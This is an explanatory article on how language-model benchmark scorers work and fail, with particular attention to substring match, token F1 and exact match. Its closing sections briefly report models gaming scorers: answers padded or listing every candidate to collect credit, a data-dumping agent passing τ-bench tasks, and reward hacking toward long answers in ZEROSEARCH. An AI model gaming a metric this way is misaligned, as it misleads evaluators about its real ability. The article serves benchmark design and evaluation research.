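# Scoring pitfalls in language-model evaluation: substring-match accuracy and mean reciprocal rank for masked-token prediction

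## From model output to benchmark score

A language-model benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, each stored with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. Someone runs a model on the collection, and a small program called the scorer marks each output by comparing it with the reference answer. The average mark is the score reported in a paper or on a leaderboard.

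Substring match and mean reciprocal rank are two of the simplest scoring rules. Substring match counts a free-text answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Mean reciprocal rank is used for models that fill in a blank, and it gives more credit the higher the correct word ranks among the model's guesses. Both rules depend on the same model output, a list of numbers with one entry for each token the model can produce.

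### Tokens, logits and softmax

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The original English BERT, the best-known fill-in-the-blank model, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the related multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa has 250,000, according to *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026).

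Tokenizers can split the same word differently. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of "Togo", which the version of BERT that ignores capital letters keeps whole and the version that preserves them splits into "To" and "go". This hardly matters for a model that writes free text, but a model that fills one blank with one token cannot produce a two-token answer.

At each position it has to fill, the model computes one raw score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

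probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, work through this calculation for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

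Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so anyone who needs only the ranking can read it from the logits. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", which makes "all" exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as probable.

### A written answer and a ranked list

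Models such as GPT, Claude and Llama generate text from left to right. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule picks one token, and the program appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text as input. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model might give the highest probability first to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been appended, to "Darwin".

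The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the toy example it would pick "all" about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. Either way, the scorer usually receives only the finished string, without the probabilities, so it can't distinguish a "Paris" that the model gave a probability near 1 from an unlikely "Paris" drawn by chance.

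A masked language model is instead trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. To test such a model, an evaluator writes a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a blank, and puts a special mask token in the blank. The model returns a probability for every vocabulary entry at that position. Sorting the entries by probability gives a ranked list, with 30,000 candidates in BERT's case, so the evaluator can see the correct token's rank even when it isn't first.

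The model card *ModernBERT-base in Core ML* reports that ModernBERT, a recent masked-token model, ranks Dublin first for the capital of Ireland, followed by Cork, Belfast and London. After conversion to Apple's Core ML format, the same model still ranks Dublin first but puts Belfast ahead of Cork. The software that runs a model can therefore change the order of its lower-ranked predictions, and a score based only on first place would not reflect that change.

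Most masked models in use today are encoders, which turn text into numbers for search, classification and extracting names. The current generation includes ModernBERT, which *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced for these tasks, and the multilingual model from *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on more than 1,800 languages. Masked diffusion language models, surveyed in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), adapt BERT's training method to write whole texts. They start from a row of blanks and fill in a few at each pass.

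### The steps between a prompt and a score

In her 2025 slides on evaluation, Clémentine Fourrier divides the path to a score into three stages: an input from a dataset, the model's prediction, and a metric that scores the prediction. Dividing the path into six steps makes errors easier to find. The table follows one fact through all six, once as a question to a text generator and once as a cloze prompt to a masked model.

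| Step | As a question | As a cloze prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What is the capital of France?" | "The capital of France is ____." |
| Model | Computes logits for the next token, many times over | Computes logits for the blank, once |
| Decoding | Picks one token at a time and builds "The capital of France is Paris." | Picks nothing; the program sorts the vocabulary |
| Extraction | Keeps the whole sentence, or cuts out the part that holds the answer | Finds the position of "Paris" in the list |
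| Comparison | Checks the text against the reference answer "Paris" | Turns the position into a mark |
| Average | Takes the mean mark over all questions | Takes the mean mark over all blanks |

Both prompts can come from the same database entry. As Wiland and colleagues explain, a knowledge base stores the fact as a triple (France, has-capital, Paris), and a template with slots for the two names turns the triple into a sentence with a blank.

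Developers usually put a standing instruction before the question in the prompt, such as a request to answer concisely, and this text also affects the model's output. The model may reply "Paris", give a full sentence, or add a paragraph on the city's history. All three replies are correct, so the later steps must handle each of them.

Format starts to affect the score when the answer is extracted from the model's output. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit for running evaluations, has one scorer for prompts that tell the model to end its reply with the word "ANSWER" and its answer. According to Inspect's *Scorers* documentation page, a reply that is empty or lacks the required pattern counts as incorrect and adds zero to the average. A reply that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but omits the final line therefore gets the same score as one that names Lyon.

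The comparison step usually begins with normalisation, which means cleaning both strings first, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. Besides substring match, two string comparisons are common:

- Exact match marks an output correct only if the whole of it equals a reference answer after normalisation: "paris." matches "Paris", and "Paris, France" does not.
- Token F1 is the harmonic mean of word precision and word recall: "Paris, France" against "Paris" has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

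The same correct answer can get different scores depending on the comparison rule. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." Exact match gives the reply 0. Token F1 gives it 0.33, because only one of the five words left after dropping the article matches. Substring match gives it 1, because the reply contains "Paris".

The effect also shows up with human answers. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, had at least three human answers for each question in its development and test sets. The paper scored the second answer against the others as if it were a model's output. On the test set, humans got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by token F1. Most of the mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". A model with 77% exact match on that test would have equaled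 human performance, which is hard to tell from the score alone.

Cloze scoring has fewer sources of error because nobody has to interpret a sentence. In the sample code that Warner and colleagues published with ModernBERT, the top token for the capital of France is "Paris", so the item scores 1. At a lower rank, it would have scored a fraction. But the predicted token includes a space before "Paris", and an evaluator who looks up the entry without the space will get the rank of a different token.

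The final average doesn't show how the five earlier steps were done. Two published scores on the same dataset are comparable only if those steps match, or if someone has checked that the differences don't matter.

### False credit and false rejection

A scorer that gives only "correct" or "wrong" can make two kinds of error. It can mark a wrong answer correct (false credit, or a false positive) or mark a right answer wrong (false rejection, or a false negative). To find out how often each happens, people have to read a batch of answers and compare their own verdicts with the scorer's.

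*VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tiny details in crowded images, includes such an audit. Its scorer first tries exact match after normalisation. If that fails, it passes the answer to a model judge, a language model (here Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) that decides whether the answer agrees with the reference answer. Three human reviewers then went through 1,800 scored answers from six model runs:

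| | Humans find the answer right | Humans find the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer marks it correct | Earned credit: 790 | False credit: 61 |
| Scorer marks it wrong | False rejection: 3 | Earned rejection: 946 |

One answer wrongly marked correct was "A Hello Kitty doll", where the reference answer was "Cat". One of the three answers wrongly marked incorrect gave four Chinese characters from an object in the picture, where the reference answer had only the first two.

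The scorer and the human reviewers agreed on 96.4% of the answers. In almost all the other cases, the scorer accepted an answer that the reviewers rejected, so the errors did not cancel out. Average accuracy was 47.3% by the scorer's marks and 44.1% by the reviewers', a 3.2-point gap that the agreement rate does not show.

It is more useful to turn the table into two rates. The false-credit rate is the share of wrong answers that the scorer marks correct, here 61 out of 1,007, or 6.1%. The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that it marks wrong, here 3 out of 793, or 0.4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two rates determine the score that an evaluator should expect to see. They write about model judges, but the arithmetic holds for any scorer that marks answers correct or wrong:

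expected score = true accuracy × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false-credit rate

If the VisualNeedle rates held for every model, a weak model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 15.4%, and a strong model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 90.3%. The weak model would gain more because it produces more wrong answers, each of which has a chance of false credit. The gap between the models would therefore shrink from 80 points to about 75. In practice, the rates differ between models. In the VisualNeedle audit, the correction ranged from 4.7 points for the weakest model to zero for one of the two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

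A judge that rejects more right answers can also bias the score downwards. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Under this judge, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 84%. At 75% the errors cancel and the score is correct, although the judge has misgraded 150 answers in every 1,000, with 75 false credits and 75 false rejections. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that the individual marks are correct, and anyone who uses those marks, say to study which questions a model fails, will have all 150 errors in their data.

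Whether false rejection or false credit is worse depends on what the score is for. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), a study of machine-read handwritten answers, treats false rejection as the harmful error because it takes away points a student has earned, while false credit is at worst lenient. The setting chosen for that reason produced 14 false rejections among 3,141 answer positions. Under a sample grading scale, three of the 61 exams received a worse grade and four received a better one. On a benchmark, false credit is often the worse error because it makes a model look more able than it is. But false rejection can also put models in the wrong order, for example when a strict scorer compares a model that answers in full sentences with one that answers in single words.

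## How to score an answer by substring match

Chat models tend to answer in sentences, so exact match rejects many of their right answers, such as "Niamey is the capital of Niger." when the reference answer is "Niger". RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes one alternative, log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a list of answer options. It suited early models that couldn't always answer in a clean format, but it requires that list. Another alternative is to extract a marked final answer, which works only if the model follows the required format. Substring match needs neither a list of options nor a fixed format.

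Papers also call the method "contains", "includes" or "cover exact match". In a typical case, *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) trained models on new documents and then asked 1,000 questions about each of four collections of text. The reference answers were spans from the documents, while a reply could run to 500 tokens. They marked a reply correct if any reference answer appeared in it after simple normalisation, and they also had a model judge grade the replies. Both scorers showed the same relative trends, which is some support for using substring match to compare variants of the same model, though two scorers can rank variants the same way and still give them different accuracies.

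### The procedure

1. Choose the text to search, either the whole output or only the part that holds the final answer.
2. Normalise that text and every reference answer in the same way.
3. Check whether each reference answer occurs in the text as an unbroken run of characters.
4. Record 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise.
5. Average the marks over all questions.

This Python code covers steps 2 to 4. Its normalisation lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and articles, and collapses repeated spaces.

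```python
import re, string

def normalise(text):
    text = text.lower()
    text = "".join(c for c in text if c not in string.punctuation)
    text = re.sub(r"\b(a|an|the)\b", " ", text)
    return " ".join(text.split())

def substring_match(output, references, whole_words=False):
    text = normalise(output)
    refs = [normalise(r) for r in references]
    if "" in refs:
        raise ValueError("a reference answer is empty")
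    if whole_words:
        return int(any(f" {r} " in f" {text} " for r in refs))
    return int(any(r in text for r in refs))
```

The check for empty reference answers is needed because normalisation can delete a whole answer. If the reference answer is the option letter "A", deleting articles leaves an empty string, which Python finds inside every other string. Without the check, every output to that question would score 1. The check doesn't catch "Vitamin A", which is shortened to "vitamin" and therefore also matches "vitamin C". This does little harm under exact match, since "vitamin c" as a whole doesn't equal "vitamin". Evaluators who reuse a normalisation routine written for exact match should therefore print the normalised reference answers and read through the shortest ones.

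With a single reference answer, substring match behaves much like word recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output. Extra words don't lower the score. A 200-word reply that contains "Niger" once has a word precision of 1/200 and a token F1 of about 0.01, but it scores 1 by substring match, the same as a one-word reply of "Niger". Substring match and recall can differ when the reference answer has more than one word. If the reference is "Charles Darwin", the output "Darwin, Charles" has a recall of 1 and "Darwin" has a recall of 0.5, but both score 0 by substring match because neither contains the string "Charles Darwin".

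### The includes() and match() scorers in Inspect

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a substring scorer named `includes()`. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* shows its source code. The code lowercases the model's whole completion and the reference answer, then calls Python's `rfind`, which returns the position of the last occurrence, or −1 if there is none. The scorer only tests whether the result is −1, so the position of a match doesn't affect the score. For "Niamey is the capital of Niger." and "Niger", `rfind` returns 25, counting from zero, so the scorer records "C" for correct. The accuracy metric then converts "C" to 1.0 and "I", for incorrect, to 0.0.

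Lowercasing is the only normalisation in that code. This has the advantage of leaving "Vitamin A" intact, but the scorer doesn't find "St. Louis" in "St Louis", or "Charles Darwin" in a reply that puts the surname in bold with asterisks. The code also logs the full completion as the answer, so an evaluator can later see exactly which text the scorer searched. A target in Inspect can be a list of strings, but the code reads the reference answer through a property that returns a single text. Anyone with several accepted answers should first test the installed version on a question that has two.

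Inspect's `match()` instead checks by default whether the output ends with the reference answer, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. Other settings check the beginning, check anywhere, or require the whole output to equal the reference. The default suits prompts that make the model put its answer last. If the reference answer is "Niger", `includes()` accepts "Niger? No, it's Mali." and `match()` correctly rejects it. But `match()` also wrongly rejects "Niger is the country whose capital is Niamey.", which `includes()` accepts.

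Checking the position of a match doesn't ensure that it is a whole word either. With the setting that looks at the beginning, the answer "Nigeria" matches the target "Niger". A final full stop can also affect the score. The Inspect page lists case and white space as what `match()` ignores, while the equivalent function in Tidyverse's vitals, a package for the R language, also ignores punctuation. Scoring one test reply that ends in a full stop will show how a given version behaves.

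`match()` has a separate mode for numbers. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains that this mode strips currency symbols and thousands separators but keeps the percent sign, because "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. An evaluator who wants to accept both forms has to list both. `includes()` would find "60" in "60%", but also in "160" and "1960".

### Which text to search

Searching the whole output ensures that the scorer doesn't miss a correct answer just because the model left out a required phrase. But it can also give credit for a wrong answer, because a long output may name several candidates before the final answer, and the reference answer may be among the rejected ones. An output cut off by the length limit can also mention the reference answer before the model gives a final answer.

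An evaluator can score both ways and report both numbers. lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source toolkit, allows this, and its *Scoring & Metrics* gives a sample configuration with two pipelines for the same outputs. The strict pipeline extracts the number after "The answer is" and applies exact match, while the flexible one skips the extraction and ignores case. A large gap between the two scores suggests that many replies break the required format, and reading a few of them will usually show why.

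Reasoning models write intermediate text before the reply, and there is a strong case for removing it before scoring. The model uses that text to weigh candidates, so it is likely to contain the reference answer whether or not the model chooses it. Some providers also return the reasoning while others hide it, so keeping it would give the first group more text in which to score a match. Removal does mean that a model scores 0 if it puts the answer only in the reasoning and leaves the reply empty, but that score is defensible because a user who sees only the reply gets no answer. If the marker that closes the reasoning is missing, the model probably ran out of tokens, and the evaluator should treat the item as unanswered instead of searching the whole output.

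Agents, which use tools over many steps, produce still more text to choose from. The evaluation toolkit from Letta, an agent software company, requires every scorer to specify which text it searches, such as the last message or the arguments of a tool call. This choice can change whether an answer is marked correct, since an agent may put the correct name in a search query and then report a different one.

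Searching the whole output is usually safe in a hidden-flag task, an agent test where the model explores a computer system to find a secret string. A long, random string has no synonyms, and a model is very unlikely to produce it by accident. UK AISI uses `includes()` in its example of such a task.

### Characters, whole words and case

Character-level matching accepts the reference answer inside a longer word. This helps with inflected languages such as Finnish, where "Pariisissa" ("in Paris") contains "Pariisi" ("Paris"). It also helps with Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, so a whole-word test would first need a program to split the text into words. The drawbacks are more visible in English, where "Nigeria" contains "Niger" and "13" contains "3".

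Whole-word matching prevents both of those errors, but it can still match the wrong name. "Guinea" is a whole word in "Equatorial Guinea", which is a different country. Whole-word matching also depends on how the normalisation handles punctuation. The function above deletes punctuation, so "Niger's capital" becomes "nigers capital" and the whole-word test fails to find "Niger". Replacing punctuation with a space fixes this case but breaks others. "U.S." becomes two separate letters that no longer match "US", and "3.5" becomes "3 5", which contains the whole word "3".

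Most evaluators ignore case so that "paris" counts as a match for "Paris". This causes problems mainly for abbreviations. In lowercase, "US" matches both the letters inside "Russia" and the whole word "us" in "tell us more". A dataset with many abbreviations may need case-sensitive matching for those answers only.

By default, `includes()` ignores case, while the exact-match metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library respects it. Someone who moves a test from one tool to the other can change the case rule without noticing.

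### Several reference answers

Many datasets store a list of aliases, such as "Niger" and "Republic of the Niger". A longer list reduces false rejection. Under exact match, an extra alias adds little risk, because it only helps an output that consists of that alias alone. Under substring match, any alias can match by accident, and short ones are the most likely to. If "US" is an alias for the United States, a character-level, case-insensitive scorer accepts "Russia" as correct. An alias that contains a shorter alias is redundant, since any output with "Republic of the Niger" already contains "Niger".

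When the reference is a list of answers, matching any one of them is usually enough. The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* shows an exact-match function that gives 1 if the output matches any listed target. OpenAI's older open-source evals likewise accept either one string or a list as the reference answer, according to a copy of the guide published by Spice AI, a data software company.

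Accepting a match with any one reference answer is wrong for questions with several parts. For the question "Which two rivers meet at Khartoum?", with the reference answers "Blue Nile" and "White Nile", the answer "the Blue Nile and the Atbara" scores 1. Requiring both strings rules out that answer, but also rules out the correct answer "the Blue and White Niles", which contains "White Nile" but not "Blue Nile". Giving half a mark for each river found avoids an all-or-nothing score but makes the average harder to compare with ordinary accuracy. Future AGI's *Contains*, the documentation of a commercial evaluation tool, describes separate checks for any, all and none of a list. In a tool that has only the "any" rule, listing two required parts makes them alternatives, and the question gets much easier without any warning.

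### One direction or both

Substring match normally checks whether the output contains the reference answer. Some scorers also check the reverse, so that shorter answers can pass. If the reference answer is "Charles Darwin", the output "Darwin" passes only the reverse check. But "Charles" also passes it, and so does the single letter "a". Every string contains the empty string, so the code has to reject empty outputs before the comparison. Adding "Darwin" to the list of aliases also lets it pass, with less risk of accepting wrong answers.

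The name of a scoring function often doesn't show which test it performs. `fuzzy_match` has at least three meanings:

- In OpenAI's open-source evals, it accepts containment in either direction, as Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals* explains.
- In OpenAI's later hosted service, it measures how similar two strings are, according to OpenAI's *Graders*.
- In the evaluation toolkit from NVIDIA, it means containment after normalisation, with an optional list of correct answers.

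The output "Darwin" would pass the first, receive a similarity score from the second, and fail the third unless "Darwin" is on the list.

OpenAI's hosted service has its own substring tests, `like`, which respects case, and `ilike`, which ignores it. OpenAI defines both as checking whether the input contains the reference. Microsoft, which offers the same graders on its Azure cloud, describes `like` as a pattern match with wildcards. In database languages, a `like` pattern without wildcards must match the whole string, so under that reading "Paris" would not match a full sentence containing it. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and anyone who repeats an old evaluation elsewhere will have to work out which of these tests it used.

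lm-evaluation-harness has no containment test among its built-in metrics. Its usual route is to extract the answer and apply exact match, though a task can supply its own Python function. A paper that names only the harness therefore leaves open whether it used substring match.

### Six outputs, four scores

The table shows the scores for six possible outputs to the question "Which country has Niamey as its capital?" The only reference answer is "Niger", and all four scorers use the normalisation in the code above.

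| Output | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring, characters | Substring, whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Niger" | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| "Niamey is the capital of Niger." | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| "The Republic of the Niger" | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| "Níger" (the Spanish spelling) | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nigeria" | No | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| "Mali, not Niger." | No | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
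| Average | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Exact match accepts only one of the four right answers. Character-level matching accepts three, but also accepts two wrong ones. "The Republic of the Niger" is right and "Mali, not Niger." is wrong, but each of the four scorers gives both the same mark, so no combination of these scores could separate them.

Whole-word matching gives the true average of 0.67 only because its two errors cancel. It wrongly accepts the Mali answer and wrongly rejects the Spanish spelling. If the evaluator fixes the accent problem by adding "Níger" to the reference answers, the score rises to 0.83, which is further from the true average even though only one error remains.

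Inspect's `cascade()` runs several scorers in order and by default stops at the first one that marks the output correct, so a slow or expensive scorer, such as a model judge, runs only on the remaining outputs. UK AISI warns that this assumes the earlier scorers never mark a wrong output correct. If character-level matching ran first, "Nigeria" and "Mali, not Niger." would both be marked correct and never reach the judge. Exact match would accept only the first output and pass the other five to the judge. VisualNeedle used this order, with exact match before the judge.

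## How substring match credits wrong and verbose answers

When the correct answer is "Niger", substring match accepts "Nigeria" because it compares characters, and it accepts "Mali, not Niger." because it ignores the words around a match. Most false credit has one of these two causes. Evaluators can prevent some of it, for example by matching whole words or asking for the answer on a marked line. String rules can't reliably catch the rest because it depends on what the sentence means.

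A long answer isn't wrong in itself, but the extra words are free whether they complete a sentence or add a second guess.

### The reference answer inside another word

All five wrong outputs in this table score 1 under character-level matching that ignores case.

| Question | Reference answer | Wrong output | Where it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which country was the poet Hafez born? | Iran | "Albania, near Tirana" | T**iran**a |
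| Which country has Muscat as its capital? | Oman | "Romania" | R**oman**ia |
| What sex is a drone bee? | male | "Female" | Fe**male** |
| Is this proof correct or incorrect? | correct | "Incorrect" | In**correct** |
| How many sides does a heptagon have? | 7 | "Eight, as in my 1987 textbook" | 198**7** |

Substring match is most likely to credit wrong answers when the reference answer is short, especially when one label contains another. On a dataset whose only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", a model that always answers "incorrect" scores 100%, because that word contains both labels.

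Whole-word matching rejects all five outputs, but numbers need more care. A normalisation routine that deletes punctuation turns "3.5" into "35" and "-7" into "7", so the wrong answers "35" and "7" pass even under exact match. Reading the answer and the reference as numbers before deleting any punctuation prevents both errors. However, "7 million" can still match "7" unless the evaluator requires the answer to contain only the number, or stores the unit with the reference.

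### Fragments that pass in the reverse direction

Scorers that also accept an output contained in the reference answer give false credit to fragments, such as "Charles" for "Charles Darwin". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) measured the effect of this reverse check by rescoring Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to 35,821 trivia questions without it. Accuracy fell by 1.48 percentage points for the "Raw" baseline, 1.24 points for a version trained with FSPO, and 0.31 points for a version trained with CorVer, the paper's own method.

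Some of the lost matches were presumably right answers in a shorter form, such as "Darwin", so these drops are better read as upper limits on the false credit removed. The reverse check also affects models unequally, since CorVer's lead over FSPO was 5.38 points with the check and 6.31 without it.

### Denials

If the reference answer is "Paris", substring match gives the output "It was not Paris." a score of 1. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which its whole-word matcher would credit when the right answer is Hopper. Mistral's answers were long enough for this to matter, so the researchers had a language model read them in full. For the other models, they only used a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to look for negations.

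Such a pattern works better for finding suspicious answers than for scoring. Suppose a rule rejects any match that has "not" among the three words before it. The rule correctly rejects "It was not Paris." but also rejects the right answer "It was not London but Paris." It wrongly accepts "Anywhere but Paris" and "Paris is the usual guess, and it's wrong", because neither contains "not". A longer list of negative words would catch more denials but also reject more right answers.

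Yes-or-no questions have a related problem. If the reference answer is "no", whole-word matching accepts "There is no doubt that it is", even though it means yes. If the reference answer is "yes", matching can reject a right answer that never uses the word. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) quotes a reply from Mistral-7B to a question about whether two filmmakers had the same nationality. The reply ended "Both are of the same nationality", which agrees with the reference answer "yes" but doesn't contain it. Asking the model to put only "yes" or "no" in a marked place, and scoring only that text, avoids both errors.

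### Text before and after the final answer

A reply can contain the right answer but give a wrong final answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might reply, "Canberra comes to mind, but I'll go with Sydney." Substring match over the whole reply scores this 1, whereas scoring only a marked final answer gives it 0.

The evaluator then has to decide which answer to score when a reply contains several marked answers. *GRASP* (2026), a method for training models that search for information, uses the last one because it reflects the model's final choice. A code sample in NVIDIA's *equivalence match* takes the first. If a reply gives "Answer: B" and later corrects it to "Answer: C", *GRASP* scores C and the NVIDIA sample scores B.

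The pattern in NVIDIA's sample can also match ordinary prose. It matches "Answer:" followed by a letter standing alone as a word, so it rejects "Answer: Because" but reads "Answer: A strong case exists for C" as option A. NVIDIA recommends checking the extracted value against the list of allowed options, but that wouldn't catch this error because A is on the list. Requiring the letter to be the last thing on its line would prevent it.

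Some questions contain their own answer, so any reply that repeats the question scores 1. Asked "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?", a model might reply "Between Sydney and Canberra, the capital is Sydney." This reply is wrong but scores 1 because it contains "Canberra". An easy way to find these questions is to run the scorer on the questions as if they were the model's outputs. Every question that scores 1 contains its reference answer and needs a marked answer field. Deleting the question's text from the output before scoring is less reliable, because models often rephrase the question.

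An output can also run on past the answer. A model trained only to continue text may reply "Sydney", then write a new quiz question about Parliament House and answer it with "Canberra", which substring match counts as correct. Very high temperatures can also produce rambling text that happens to contain the right answer. Cutting the output at the first line break, or at the words that introduce a new question, removes this false credit. But a cut at the first line break would lose the answer if the model opens with a line such as "Here is the answer:", so the cut should suit the model's usual output format.

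Run-on text also causes false rejections. In *Not One Belief*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued past its end-of-turn marker, printing the header of a new turn and repeating its answer. There was no space between the header and the answer, so the whole-word matcher missed the answer. Scoring only the text before the first such header changed 9% to 19% of one set of Llama's labels.

### Right names in false statements

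Germany beat Brazil 7–1 in a semi-final of the 2014 World Cup. If a model is asked who won that match against Brazil and outputs "Brazil beat Germany 7–1", substring match scores it 1 because the output contains the reference answer, "Germany". Whole-word matching and token F1 give this output the same score as the correct "Germany beat Brazil 7–1", because the two sentences contain the same words. Exact match scores both 0. Prompting for the name alone works better, since the model then has to write either "Germany" or "Brazil".

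The output "Canberra, Australia's largest city" answers the question correctly but adds a false claim. Whether it deserves a score of 1 depends on what the benchmark should measure. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) judges correctness only on the part of the reply that answers the question, and separately measures whether the documents given to the model support the rest. A benchmark that reports only substring match does not measure the accuracy of the added claims.

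If the model has to answer in free text, telling these cases apart requires a scoring method that accounts for meaning. Balamurali and Cheng use a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. They give it the question and the two answers, then combine its estimate with a substring match, using weights learned from data. On 3,000 answers, this combination agreed with human graders 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% each for the inference model alone and GPT-4o as a judge.

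The substring match added a little under one point. It gives the same signal for "Canberra" and "Sydney, not Canberra", so a positive weight also pushes answers that reject Canberra towards a pass, and the inference model has to outweigh it to fail them.

Model judges make their own mistakes on such cases. In *Not One Belief*, the judge fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance, so they kept substring matching as their main scorer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a judge's error in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites. The reference answer was a travel time of 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer that gave two parts of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53.

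### What a list of guesses earns

The output "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" names three candidates without choosing one, and scores 1. If there are m equally likely candidates and the model names k of them, the right answer is on the list with probability k/m. The expected substring score is therefore k/m, compared with 1/m for a single guess, even though naming more candidates requires no additional knowledge.

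Token F1 gives a list less credit. If every candidate is one word and the list contains the right one, precision is 1/k and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2/(k + 1). A list without the right answer gets 0. The expected score is therefore:

expected token F1 = (k / m) × 2 / (k + 1)

Suppose a model is asked which of Italy's twenty regions a village lies in, but has learned only that the village is in Italy. The table treats each region's name as one word.

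| Regions named | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.095 | 1.00 |

Naming all twenty regions raises the expected substring score from 5% to 100%. It also raises expected token F1, but always by less than a factor of two. Even small words can cancel that gain. "Molise or Puglia" has three words, so its F1 is 0.5 when one of the names is right, and its expected F1 is 0.05, the same as for a single guess.

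The calculation changes when one guess is more likely to be right than the other. If the model's best guess is right with probability p and its second guess with probability q, adding the second guess raises the expected substring-match score by q. Under token F1, naming both scores (p + q) × 2/3 on average, which is more than p only if q is greater than half of p. Hedging would therefore lower the expected F1 when the best guess has a 90% chance of being right, but raise it when the two guesses are about equally likely to be right.

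This protection weakens if the evaluator converts F1 into a right-or-wrong score. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* does this in one comparison, counting an F1 of at least 0.5 as correct. A list of three one-word names that includes the right one has an F1 of exactly 0.5, so it passes. Under that rule, a model that guesses three Italian regions instead of one triples its expected score.

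For multiple-choice questions, a scorer can reject any output that names more than one option. This doesn't work for open questions, which have no fixed set of options. A string rule also can't distinguish a list of guesses from a harmless addition, since "Paris, Lyon" and "Paris, France" have the same form. A reliable defence is to ask for one answer in a marked field and apply exact match to that field, with a good list of aliases so that fewer correct answers are rejected.

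In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles requests from airline or shop customers. The scorer checks the state of a database and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain a required text, which can be as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that simply outputs all the data passes 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks solved by an agent based on GPT-4o.

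Most of that 40% does not come from substring match. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks, because those tasks require neither a database change nor any text. Dumping the data therefore adds 2 points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks, and these increases better estimate what substring match contributed.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark makers has three items on substring match: the scorer should handle negation, it should not reward a response for listing every possible answer, and the reference answers should be too complex to guess. In their assessment, τ-bench and WebArena fail all three.

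### What happens when a model is trained on the score

In reinforcement learning, a program gives a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If padding or listing raises the reward, training will tend to produce more of it, even though nobody asked for it. This is usually called reward hacking.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained models to answer questions with the help of a simulated search engine. In preliminary experiments, the model tended to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. The researchers call the reward in those experiments exact match, a term they define as strict equality for their final evaluation. But strict equality gives no credit for a long answer that merely includes the reference, so it wouldn't encourage this behaviour, while a substring test or word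 recall would. The name therefore probably covers two different rules.

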